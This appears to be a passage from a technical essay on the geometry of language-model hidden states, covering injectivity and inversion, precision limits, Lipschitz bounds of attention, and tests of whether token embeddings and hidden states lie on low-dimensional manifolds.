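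The p-value for the combined effect needs similar care. The effect's standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}$, which shrinks with each added draw, so even a tiny average effect becomes significant with enough draws. The spread of the effect sizes doesn't shrink like this. If the association is reversed in a tenth of the draws, it will still be reversed in about a tenth after a million draws.

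## Why can hidden states not be listed and compared as words are?

A computer can search a whole table of word vectors, but there are far too many hidden states to check them all. The association test for hidden states therefore draws contexts at random. The result of checking only some states depends on which ones are checked. The distance between two states is also hard to interpret, because the model may process close states very differently.

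### Too many texts to list

GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An ordinary computer can compare all of the roughly 1.26 billion pairs of their static embeddings. But there are $50{,}257^3 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{14}$ texts of three tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, a hidden state has 768 numbers. Storing one state per three-token text, at two bytes per number, would take about 195,000 terabytes for a single layer.

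GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, and the number of texts that fill this window is

$$50{,}257^{1024} \approx 10^{4814}.$$

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to list. With only two sensible choices at each position, there would be about $10^{308}$ texts, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

### Neighbours depend on the corpus

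Researchers cannot list every possible hidden state, so they collect hidden states from a sample of texts. This works well enough for averages, such as the average cosine between a word's occurrences, because a larger sample gives a better estimate for a specified kind of text. A hidden state's nearest neighbour is less reliable, because a single new text can contain a closer one.

The toy model shows how easily this happens. Its embeddings are bank = (1, 1), river = (0, 2) and money = (2, 0). "Bank" has a dot product of 2 with every token, so it attends equally to everything up to and including itself. Its state is therefore (1, 1) plus the average embedding of the text so far. In "river bank" this gives (1.5, 2.5). Here is the nearest neighbour of that state, by cosine, in three tiny corpora:

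| Texts in the corpus | Nearest neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "money bank", "river" | "bank" in "money bank" | 0.88 |
| "money money bank", "river" | "river" | 0.86 |
| "money money bank", "river", "river river bank" | "bank" in "river river bank" | 0.997 |

Two people studying the same hidden state from the same model could reach different conclusions if they used different corpora. One might conclude from the first corpus that "bank" stays close to other uses of "bank" whatever the context, while the other might conclude from the second that "bank", when it refers to a riverbank, has come to mean a sort of river.

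Static embeddings depend on a corpus only during training, so everyone who looks up "frog" in the same GloVe table gets the same neighbours. Two people with the same transformer can get different neighbours if they collect its hidden states from different corpora.

### The same distance can have different effects

Word2vec and GloVe train directly on dot products between vectors, so those dot products are meaningful. A transformer is trained only on its final prediction, which doesn't directly constrain the dot products between states in its middle layers. Depending on the layers that follow, a difference between two of these states can have a large effect on the prediction or none.

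The distance between two states can be a poor guide to how much their predictions differ, even at the last layer, where only the unembedding matrix remains to be applied. Suppose again that the toy model uses its embeddings for unembedding. The states (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5) are 1.4 apart, and moving from the first to the second cuts the probability of "river" from 67 to 9 percent. The state (11.5, 12.5) is 14 away from (1.5, 2.5) but gives the same probabilities, because moving there adds 20 to all three scores. Mabrok makes the same point about real models and proposes measuring distance by the change in the predicted probabilities.

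In earlier layers, one has to run the rest of the model to find out what a difference does. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two texts and recorded the states $A$ and $B$ at their last positions after the first layer. They then ran the remaining layers on the first text with its state replaced by

$$A + \alpha (B - A),$$

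for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final state moved.

One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". A step in the middle of the line changed the final state a lot, while a step of the same length near either end hardly changed it. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed much more evenly. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the space consists of large stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that texts with similar continuations share a region.

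They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token texts from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps got steeper with model size and training, and models with random weights had almost none. Replacing the state after layer 7 of one model also produced jumps, though less sharp ones. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, so the link to meaning is less certain than the jumps.

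Most points on the line between $A$ and $B$ are probably not states that any text produces, so the experiment shows more about how the later layers process points in the space than about where real states lie. It still gives good reason not to assume that a state's nearest neighbour has nearly the same effect.

### Can two texts share a hidden state?

The list of states would be shorter if many texts led to the same state. This seems plausible, since attention takes averages and a vector of fixed size has to represent a text of up to 1,024 tokens. It happens in the toy model, where "bank" and "river money bank" both end in the state (2, 2).

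In GPT-type models, however, it almost never happens with exact arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that the map from texts to final hidden states at the last position is almost surely injective, which means that different texts never give the same state. More precisely, choose the initial parameters at random from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train for any finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

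$$x \neq x' \implies h(x; \theta_T) \neq h(x'; \theta_T)$$

for all texts $x$ and $x'$ that fit in the context window, where $\theta_T$ stands for the parameters after training.

The proof concerns the set of parameters for which two fixed texts have the same hidden state. It relies on the transformer's operations being real-analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a convergent power series. This holds for sums, products, exponentials, the softmax, normalisation with the usual small constant in the denominator, and smooth activation functions such as GELU, but not for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so the squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the parameters.

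Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. A single set of parameters that gives the two texts different states rules out the first case, and the proof constructs one. If the texts differ in their last token or in length, the proof switches off the layers, so that the state is just the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If they differ only earlier, it puts almost all of one attention head's weight on the first difference.

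Both cases appear in the toy model. If we change the embedding of "river" to $(0, y)$, the text "river money bank" ends in (2, 2) only when $y = 2$, because only then does "bank" attend equally to all three tokens. A random $y$ has zero probability of being exactly 2. But "river money bank" and "money river bank" end in the same state for every $y$, because the toy model ignores position. Real models use position, which is why, as the proof shows, some choice of parameters always separates two texts.

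There are roughly $10^{9628}$ pairs of texts that fill GPT-2's window. Because this number is finite, the parameter choices that make at least one pair collide still have measure zero in total, so a random choice of parameters avoids every collision.

The proof must also show that training doesn't lead to parameters that cause a collision. A gradient descent step changes $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The Jacobian of this map has a nonzero determinant except on a set of measure zero. Outside that set, the step can stretch and bend the parameter space, but it can't flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a density after one step, and so after any finite number of steps. The theorem doesn't cover the limit of infinitely many steps.

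von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend it to the model's output, so that two different texts almost surely give different next-token probabilities as well.

### What happens with finite precision

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. Testing real models is therefore useful, although no test can cover more than a tiny share of the pairs.

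*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* compared the last-position states of 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources in each of six models. None of the 5 billion pairs in each model collided, meaning that no two states were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. A further test added every possible next token to each of the ten texts with the closest states. For Gemma 3 1B this gave 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

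These distances grow with depth, but that doesn't mean deeper layers separate texts better. Von Strauss found the same trend in Llama and Qwen models, though dividing the distances by the average length of the states, which also grows with depth, mostly removed it. Von Strauss also found that the distance between two states, divided by the number of differing tokens, shrank for longer texts. This doesn't necessarily mean that longer texts are separated less well, because two random texts differ in more places when they are longer, so the ratio falls even if the distance stays the same.

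Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, can produce collisions when it is applied to the hidden states themselves. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving the weights alone, and found 1,713 colliding pairs with 4 bits and none with 8. Rounding the states forces them onto a coarse grid, so different states can end up with the same value. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports no collisions in models with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, whose states can still take a huge number of values.

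How coarse the grid can safely be depends on the smallest distance $m$ between two states. They stay distinct if rounding moves each by less than $m/2$. With a grid of step $\delta$, each of the $d$ coordinates moves by at most $\delta/2$, so the whole vector moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. It is therefore enough that

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Von Strauss set the step from the largest coordinate anywhere in the layer. Hidden states tend to have a few very large coordinates, so this step was probably much too coarse for the rest. Giving each coordinate its own scale might well avoid many of the collisions.

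At low enough precision, however, collisions are unavoidable. A GPT-2 state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has 12,288 bits, so it can take at most $2^{12288} \approx 10^{3699}$ values. There are more possible texts than that once they are 787 tokens long, so some of them must share a state. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact real numbers, because there are infinitely many of those. The count also doesn't show which texts collide, and they could all be gibberish. With 32-bit numbers there are about $10^{7398}$ possible states, too many for this argument to prove that any texts collide.

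Repetitive texts are a more practical problem because their states can become too close to distinguish. In the toy model, a text of $n$ tokens that starts with "river" and continues with only "bank" ends in the state $(2 - 1/n,\ 2 + 1/n)$. If every token is "bank", the state is (2, 2). The two states are never equal, but they get closer as the text grows. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the first state also rounds to (2, 2) once the text is longer than 256 tokens.

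Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a similar result for transformers in which information about position fades with distance. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token, and show that the two final states can get arbitrarily close as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. The problem may also affect answers. When asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

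States can also be close without any repetition. *TIDE* (2026) compares the hidden states of a one-billion-parameter Llama-type model on sentences that differ in a single token. For some pairs of tokens, the states stayed close in all but the last few layers, and for some pairs of numbers they were still close in the last layer.

The theorem also assumes that parameters are not forced to be equal. If two tokens share one embedding, swapping them never changes any hidden state. Using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as some models do, does not cause this problem, because each token still has its own row. Von Strauss also points out that the proof that training preserves injectivity does not cover common practices such as clipping large gradients and updating the weights in low precision.

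### Keeping information is not the same as making it readable

If different texts give different hidden states, then a state determines its text, at least with exact arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses this to recover a text from its hidden states. In a GPT-type model, the state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then does the same at the second position, where again only one token is unknown.

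Recovering a text of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary this way takes at most about a million attempts, although there are about $10^{94}$ such texts. SIPIT recovered every token of 100 such texts, 10 of which were random sequences. It also recovered every token of 10-token texts in a test with 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the text, but the researchers have no efficient way to recover the text from it. Hu and colleagues similarly prove that, under mild conditions and given unlimited data, a model's answers to unrelated questions identify the hidden instructions behind them. In practice, they can only search for instructions close to the originals.

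Injectivity is a weak property. A text can be encoded as a single number by giving every token a five-digit number and writing these one after another behind a decimal point, with a 1 after the last to mark the end. Different texts then give different numbers, so a single coordinate can preserve the whole text. But we would not expect texts with neighbouring numbers to have related meanings, except when they happen to begin alike.

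The theorem also covers untrained models. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language but still gives every text its own state, so injectivity can't be what makes a trained model's states useful. This fits Von Strauss's measurements, in which the separation between a small GPT-2's states showed no systematic change as the model learned to predict text.

For interpretability research, this means that failing to find a fact about the text in a hidden state doesn't show that the fact is missing. Finding it also shows little unless the method is simple, because a sufficiently powerful decoder could reconstruct the text and work out the answer itself. That is why researchers often prefer linear classifiers and also test whether changing the state changes what the model does.

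### What "continuous" means here

A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context window can process only finitely many texts, so it can reach only finitely many hidden states at each position and layer. These states are separate points in a continuous space, like the rows of an embedding matrix, but there are far too many to list. This does not settle whether they lie close to a smooth surface.

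What is continuous is the map that produces them. After looking up the embeddings, the model only does arithmetic on vectors, and this arithmetic works for any vectors, whether or not they belong to tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens, the layers compute a function

$$F: (\mathbb{R}^d)^n \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

from $n$ input vectors to the state at the last position. The $N^n$ possible texts of that length are isolated points in the domain of $F$, but $F$ also has a value everywhere between and beyond them.

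The toy model can take the vector (0.5, 1.5) as input, the midpoint between the embeddings of "bank" and "river", followed by "bank". The state at "bank" is then (1.75, 2.25), halfway between its states in "bank bank" and "river bank". In real models it would rarely be exactly halfway. The first vector also doesn't have to lie between embeddings. If it is (−10, 12), the state at "bank" is (−3.5, 7.5). No text ending in "bank" can produce this state, because an average of the three embeddings never has a negative coordinate.

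Derivatives can be taken with respect to a vector because it can change by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. SIPIT uses derivatives with respect to the input vector to decide which tokens to try first. In GPT-2, it took 28 seconds per text on average, compared with about 3,900 seconds when it tried tokens in random order.

However, the map from inputs to hidden states is injective only on texts. A continuous map from $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each to one such vector can't be injective when $n$ is greater than one, so many different sequences of vectors must lead to the same state.

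### How fast can the map change?

The function $F$ is very smooth in one sense. With GELU or a similar activation function it is real-analytic in its inputs, so it has derivatives of every order. But smoothness alone puts no limit on how steep a function can be. The usual way to state such a limit is a Lipschitz bound. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le K \lVert x - y \rVert$$

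for all inputs $x$ and $y$. The smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. The exponential function, for example, is smooth but not Lipschitz, because it gets steeper without limit.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention isn't Lipschitz either. Their argument works even when each vector is a single number. Take the inputs $s$, $-s$ and 0, and let the last position attend to all three, with query, key and value matrices that change nothing. The query is 0, so all dot products are 0, the weights are equal and the output is 0. Now increase the last input slightly. Its dot product with $s$ goes up and its dot product with $-s$ goes down, and the larger $s$ is, the faster the weights shift. The derivative of the output with respect to the last input is the variance of the three numbers plus one third:

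$$\frac{2s^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}.$$

This is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. When $s = 100$, changing the final input from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to almost 100. Since $s$ has no upper limit, no single $K$ works for all inputs.

The example needs very large inputs, so limiting their size restores a bound. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this limit is a minor restriction in practice, because a finite set of token inputs is always bounded. That argument doesn't cover experiments that feed a model arbitrary vectors. A better reason to accept the limit is that transformers normalise the vectors that go into attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that these vectors then have a maximum length $R$ that depends only on the parameters of the normalisation.

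For GPT-type attention with one head and $n$ input vectors of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that

$$K \le \sqrt{3}\, \lVert V \rVert \sqrt{\lVert A \rVert^2 R^4 (n+1) + n}.$$

Here $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For long texts the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the length doubles the bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that attention has local bounds, which grow with text length and input size, but no global bound.

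Castin and colleagues also measured how steep attention is on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so a text had to be 16 times as long for the constant to double. On inputs they designed to be difficult, it grew like $\sqrt{n}$, so the bound can't be improved much in general. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$. They attribute this faster growth to longer texts having larger vectors after normalisation, which also raises $R$.

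These results are about a single attention step. Normalisation has its own Lipschitz constant, which can be large because dividing a very short vector by its length magnifies small changes. A whole model is usually bounded by multiplying the constants of all its steps, and the product quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each of 12 layers could stretch a difference by a factor of 10, the bound for the model would be $10^{12}$. This would guarantee nearly equal outputs only for states far closer together than the closest pairs in the collision tests. Measurements on particular states, like those of Janiak and colleagues, are much more informative about whether two neighbours have similar effects.

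## Do hidden states lie on a smooth surface?

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point. The Earth's surface, for example, is curved, but a flat street map works well within a town, and two coordinates specify any location. If hidden states lay close to a smooth manifold of, say, 20 dimensions, then 20 coordinates would be enough to tell a state from its neighbours, even though each state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These coordinates, together with distances along the surface, could provide much of what the word list provides for static embeddings.

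The claim that hidden states lie on a smooth surface has content only if it limits both the number of dimensions and how sharply the surface bends. Without those limits, one could say that all the hidden states lie on a one-dimensional manifold, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. That curve would be extremely long and full of sharp bends, and a position along it would reveal nothing about meaning. One could also say that the hidden states have dimension zero. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) points out that this is true of hidden states computed from tokens, since the usual definitions of dimension depend on ever smaller distances, at which isolated points have no neighbours.

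### Counting neighbours in the token table

The embedding matrix is the easiest place to start, because one can measure the distance between every two rows. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, count how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. If the tokens are spread along a line, doubling $r$ doubles the count. On a flat sheet it quadruples the count. On a surface of dimension $k$, the count is roughly $C r^k$, so

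$$\log(\text{count}) \approx k \log r + \log C,$$

and a plot on log-log axes is a straight line with slope $k$. If the slope changes significantly at some radius, they reject the hypothesis that the tokens form a manifold there.

They also test a looser hypothesis, which allows the surface some thickness. In a long, narrow strip, the count grows with slope 2 until the radius reaches the width of the strip, and with slope 1 beyond that. A "fiber bundle" generalises this by attaching a small extra space to every point of a base surface. In the strip, the base is a line and the extra space at each point is a short segment across it. The slope for a fiber bundle may fall as the radius grows but cannot rise, so a significant rise rejects this hypothesis too.

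| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Expected by chance at 0.001 | Fiber bundle rejected | Median slope, small / large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 | 108 / 5 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four tables is a manifold. They cite the rejections at particular tokens. They also cite the slope, which varies widely from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, had already reached this conclusion from the varying slopes, without a significance test. They also found negative curvature, as on a saddle.

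The rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because they affect about one token in a thousand, the rate that a threshold of 0.001 produces by chance with one test per token. Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing. If that adjustment covers every token in the vocabulary, the match is a coincidence, but if it doesn't, most of the rejections could be noise. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but share almost none of their rejected tokens. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, but chance rejections would also overlap very little. Still, the smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even after multiplying it by the number of tokens, so each model probably has at least one irregular token.

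A rejection can also mean that the surface is smooth but bends more sharply than the test allows. Some rejected tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or uses, but so do many English words that the test did not reject.

Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traces much of the variation in slope to rows of the table that lie unusually close to the origin. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two rows of length 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from a row near the origin. So when the radius around a token reaches 1, many short rows are counted almost at once, which steepens the slope and makes the estimated dimension huge.

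Quemy ran the test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens before and after removing the shortest tenth of the rows. The median slope at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with slopes above 300 fell from 82 percent to zero. At large radii the median changed little, from 46 to 57. The short rows may also account for some of the negative curvature, because the count grows faster on a saddle-like surface than on a flat one. The number of tokens formally rejected barely changed, from three to two, and about four rejections would be expected by chance in 4,000 tests at a threshold of 0.001.

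The same rows had distorted estimates for whole tables. Earlier measurements, which Quemy reproduced, seemed to show that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's token table rises from 27 in the model with 160 million parameters to 122 in the one with 12 billion. Without the shortest tenth of the rows, the estimate is between 10 and 17 at every size. Removing a random tenth instead slightly raised the estimate in the smaller Pythia models. Scaling all rows to the same length works about as well as deleting the short ones. The corrected estimates are probably too low, because a related estimator gave 28 on artificial data with 40 dimensions. But they still contradict the idea that a bigger Pythia model has a more complicated token table.

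### Does context smooth out the irregularities?

Robinson and colleagues argue that if a few tokens are irregular, attention can't reliably smooth out the irregularities by mixing each token with its context. They treat tokens as samples from an underlying space $T$, so a text of $w$ tokens is a sample from the product $T^w$, with one point of $T$ for each position. According to their Lemma 1, if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are manifolds, then so is $Y$. It would follow that if $T$ is not a manifold, $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ can't both be manifolds, so at best every other text length would be free of irregularities.

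The lemma is false when stated this generally. In 1959 the topologist R. H. Bing proved that the product of a line and a certain three-dimensional space, which is not a manifold, is ordinary four-dimensional space. The error in the lemma's proof is treating the projection from $X \times Y$ to $Y$ as a smooth map between manifolds, which already assumes that $Y$ is a manifold.

For smooth surfaces inside a space of vectors, which are the ones that matter here, the conclusion still holds and is even stronger. Suppose that $T^w$ were such a surface. The map that keeps the last token and replaces all the others with fixed tokens is smooth, sends the surface into itself, and has the same effect applied twice as applied once. By a standard theorem, the image of such a map is itself a smooth surface, and here the image is a copy of $T$. So if $T$ isn't a smooth surface, then $T^w$ isn't one for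 any $w$.

All this concerns the sequences of embeddings that enter the model. To carry the irregularities through to the output, Robinson and colleagues use a second theorem, with the conditions

$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \quad \text{and} \quad m \le w.$$

Here $w$ is the input length, $d$ is the dimension of some manifold containing $T$, $\ell$ is the width of the model's vectors, and $m$ is the number of output tokens observed. When both conditions hold, the outputs of a "generic" transformer contain an exact topological copy of $T^w$, including its irregularities.

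The first condition is that the output contains more than twice as many numbers as the input has dimensions, so that the copy has no accidental overlaps. With $w = 100$ and $d = 1{,}000$, the inputs vary in up to 100,000 dimensions, so the output needs more than 200,000 numbers. Each output token supplies $\ell = 4{,}096$, so 49 tokens are enough (200,704 numbers) but 48 are not (196,608). These numbers come from the vectors or probabilities behind each token, so someone who sees only the text has far less information.

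Robinson and colleagues use the median slopes at small radii for $d$ and a full context window for $w$. They find that Mistral and Pythia meet the conditions with 97 and 217 output tokens, while GPT-2 would need 1,038, slightly more than its window of 1,024. These token counts are too low, because the dimension of a manifold that contains every token must be at least the largest local dimension, not the median. However, Quemy's corrected median of 41 would lower GPT-2's requirement to 110.

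A bigger problem is that the theorem covers only "generic" smooth functions, which means almost all of them in a technical sense. Transformers of a given size make up a very small part of the smooth functions, so all of them could be exceptions. The injectivity proof avoids this problem by working directly with a transformer's parameters.

An irregular input space also doesn't make the output unstable. A continuous function's output changes only a little when its input changes by a small enough amount, even at a corner of the input space. Robinson and colleagues expect models to respond less consistently to prompts that contain irregular tokens, but they leave testing this to future work.

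There is some direct evidence that the shape of the token table affects a model's answers. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) tried to recover this shape for Llemma-7B without looking at the table. They gave the model each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt, had it generate 30 tokens, and recorded the three highest probabilities at each step, which gave each token a list of 90 numbers. They estimated local dimensions from these lists and compared them with estimates from the real embeddings.

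The recovered dimensions were close to the slopes at large radii, which are mostly between 5 and 10, and far below those at small radii. Tokens with unusually few neighbours in the real table also tended to get low estimates. The recovery is only partial, because the estimates were noisy and two spaces can have the same dimensions but different shapes. Still, it suggests that the coarse arrangement of the table matters more for the answers than the fine detail, much of which may come from the short rows.

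### A surface from the first layer onwards

Mabrok accepts that the token table is irregular but proposes that hidden states from layer 1 onwards lie on a smooth manifold, the "latent semantic manifold". On this view, a word is a coarse label for a region of a continuous space of meanings. Mabrok tested the idea on six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mabrok ran the models on Wikipedia text and collected about 1,800 hidden states from each layer.

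The estimated dimension rose from the first layer to a peak of 19 to 22 in the middle layers and then fell. The models' vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates, so even the peak is only 1 to 3 percent of the dimensions. Mabrok also measured curvature by fitting a flat subspace to each state and its nearest neighbours, and found almost no unexplained variance. This is weaker evidence of low curvature than it seems, because any 20 points fit exactly into a flat subspace of 19 dimensions, however curved the surface they come from. The unexplained variance can therefore be tiny just because the neighbourhoods contain few points.

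The third piece of evidence is about the limits of a finite vocabulary. Mabrok defines the margin $m(h)$ of a final hidden state as the score of the most likely token minus the score of the runner-up. A margin of 0.5 means that the top token is about 1.65 times as likely as the next. The "expressibility gap" at threshold $\varepsilon$ is the share of the manifold where the margin is below $\varepsilon$, which Mabrok interprets as states that no single token expresses well. Mabrok proves that, under some regularity conditions, this share is proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so plotting it against $\varepsilon$ on log-log axes should give a slope of 1. The six models had slopes between 0.87 and 1.12, and the straight lines fitted very well.

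But a slope of about 1 is what one would expect with or without a manifold. If the margins have a smooth distribution whose density at zero is some positive number $f(0)$, then

$$P(m < \varepsilon) \approx f(0)\,\varepsilon$$

for small $\varepsilon$. It makes no difference whether the states fill the whole space or lie on a surface. GPT-2 provides an easy check. Its median margin is 0.487. Take an exponential distribution with the same median, which involves no geometry at all. Five percent of its values are below 0.036 and 25 percent are below 0.202. In GPT-2 the corresponding margins are 0.041 and 0.228. The agreement with the theorem therefore gives almost no support to the hypothesis that a manifold exists.

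Between 40 and 51 percent of all positions have a margin below 0.5, so these models are often nearly undecided between two tokens. The median margin is larger in the bigger models, but the 5th percentile is between 0.04 and 0.06 in all six. Mabrok suggests that low-margin positions are places where the text itself could continue in more than one way. But a small margin need not mean that words fail to express the state. It may only mean that the model is uncertain whether, for example, "cup" or "glass" comes next.

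If the manifold did exist, enlarging the vocabulary would only slowly reduce the distance between hidden states and their nearest tokens. Mabrok derives a lower bound on the average squared distance that shrinks like $N^{-2/k}$ for $N$ tokens on a $k$-dimensional surface. With $k = 20$, close to the measured peaks, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many tokens ($2^{10}$).

### What the dimension estimates measure

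The low dimension is the most substantial part of Mabrok's evidence, so it matters how the estimate works. The TwoNN method, which Mabrok and many others use, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log (r_{2,i} / r_{1,i})}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, most of the volume of a ball is near its edge, so a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be at nearly the same distance from it. A ratio of these two distances close to 1 therefore indicates a high dimension, provided the points are spread evenly around each location.

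The same ratio can also change for other reasons. If every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, the estimate is $1/\log 1.2$, or about 5.5. If a layer then pushes the points apart so that both distances grow by 4, they become 5 and 5.2, and the estimate rises to about 25.5.

Schulte and Rügamer found something very similar in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through each model and recorded the last hidden state in every layer. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell slightly in the later ones. Over the same early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. The hidden state vectors also got longer. The dimension estimates followed almost the same curve as an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions, and Schulte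 and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mainly reflect this spread.

They also argue that a rise in dimension across layers can't be real. A Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, can never increase the dimension of a set. The layers of a network are Lipschitz, though attention is only if its inputs are bounded. This argument works for an image model if you consider the whole output of each layer, but it doesn't quite work for the last hidden state of a language model, because attention computes that state from all the earlier positions too. If a set of texts all end in "bank", their last states are the same at layer 0, apart from position, but differ after the first attention step. If the inputs could vary continuously, the dimension at that position could therefore rise, though never above the dimension of the whole input sequence.

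Mabrok's framework has the same problem. It describes each layer as a smooth, invertible map from one manifold to the next. Such a map preserves dimension, so the measured rise and fall in dimension would be impossible. Here too, allowing information to arrive from other positions solves the problem, but then a position's state alone no longer determines its state at the next layer.

The number of points also affects the estimate. When Quemy applied TwoNN to random samples of Pythia-160M's token table, the estimate was 161 with 1,000 rows and 14 with the whole table. The short rows exaggerate this effect, but it is still a good reason not to compare dimensions from studies with different sample sizes. Schulte and Rügamer show that nearest-neighbour methods also underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows with the dimension. Mabrok's figure of about 20 suggests that hidden states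 are far from filling the space evenly, but it doesn't establish that 20 coordinates are enough to describe them.

As a model writes a text, its successive hidden states can also be treated as a path. Researchers often measure the correlation dimension of such paths, which is $D$ if the share of pairs of states closer than $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^D$. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured this in a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the first layer, where the states are still close to the token embeddings, the path looked much like a set of random vectors, apart from repeated tokens. After the last layer, it had a far lower dimension than the space around it. The path of a generated text therefore differs in geometry from the token vectors the model starts from.

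The clear pattern at the last layer broke down when the model chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The estimated dimension also depends on how distance is measured, so Jaca and colleagues treat it only as a rough indicator. It depends on the range of distances included as well. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026), which tracks the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-4B-Base during generation, reports distances from about 100 to 10,000. An earlier study had used only those from about 100 to 500, and with that range, small additions to the text changed the estimate considerably. Even a reliable low value for one path would not show that all paths share a low-dimensional surface.

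### Measuring distance by predictions

One part of Mabrok's framework is useful whether or not there is a manifold. The ordinary distance between two final hidden states says little about how much their predictions differ, as the toy model showed. The Fisher metric instead measures a small step by how much it changes the predicted probabilities. For a step $\delta$ from a state $h$ with token probabilities $p$, the squared length is

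$$\delta^\top W^\top \left( \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top \right) W \delta = \sum_t p_t \left( w_t \cdot \delta - \bar{s} \right)^2,$$

where $w_t \cdot \delta$ is the change in the score of token $t$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these changes, weighted by probability. In other words, the squared length is the variance of the score changes. If a step raises every score by the same amount, the variance is zero and so is the length, which is right because the prediction stays the same.

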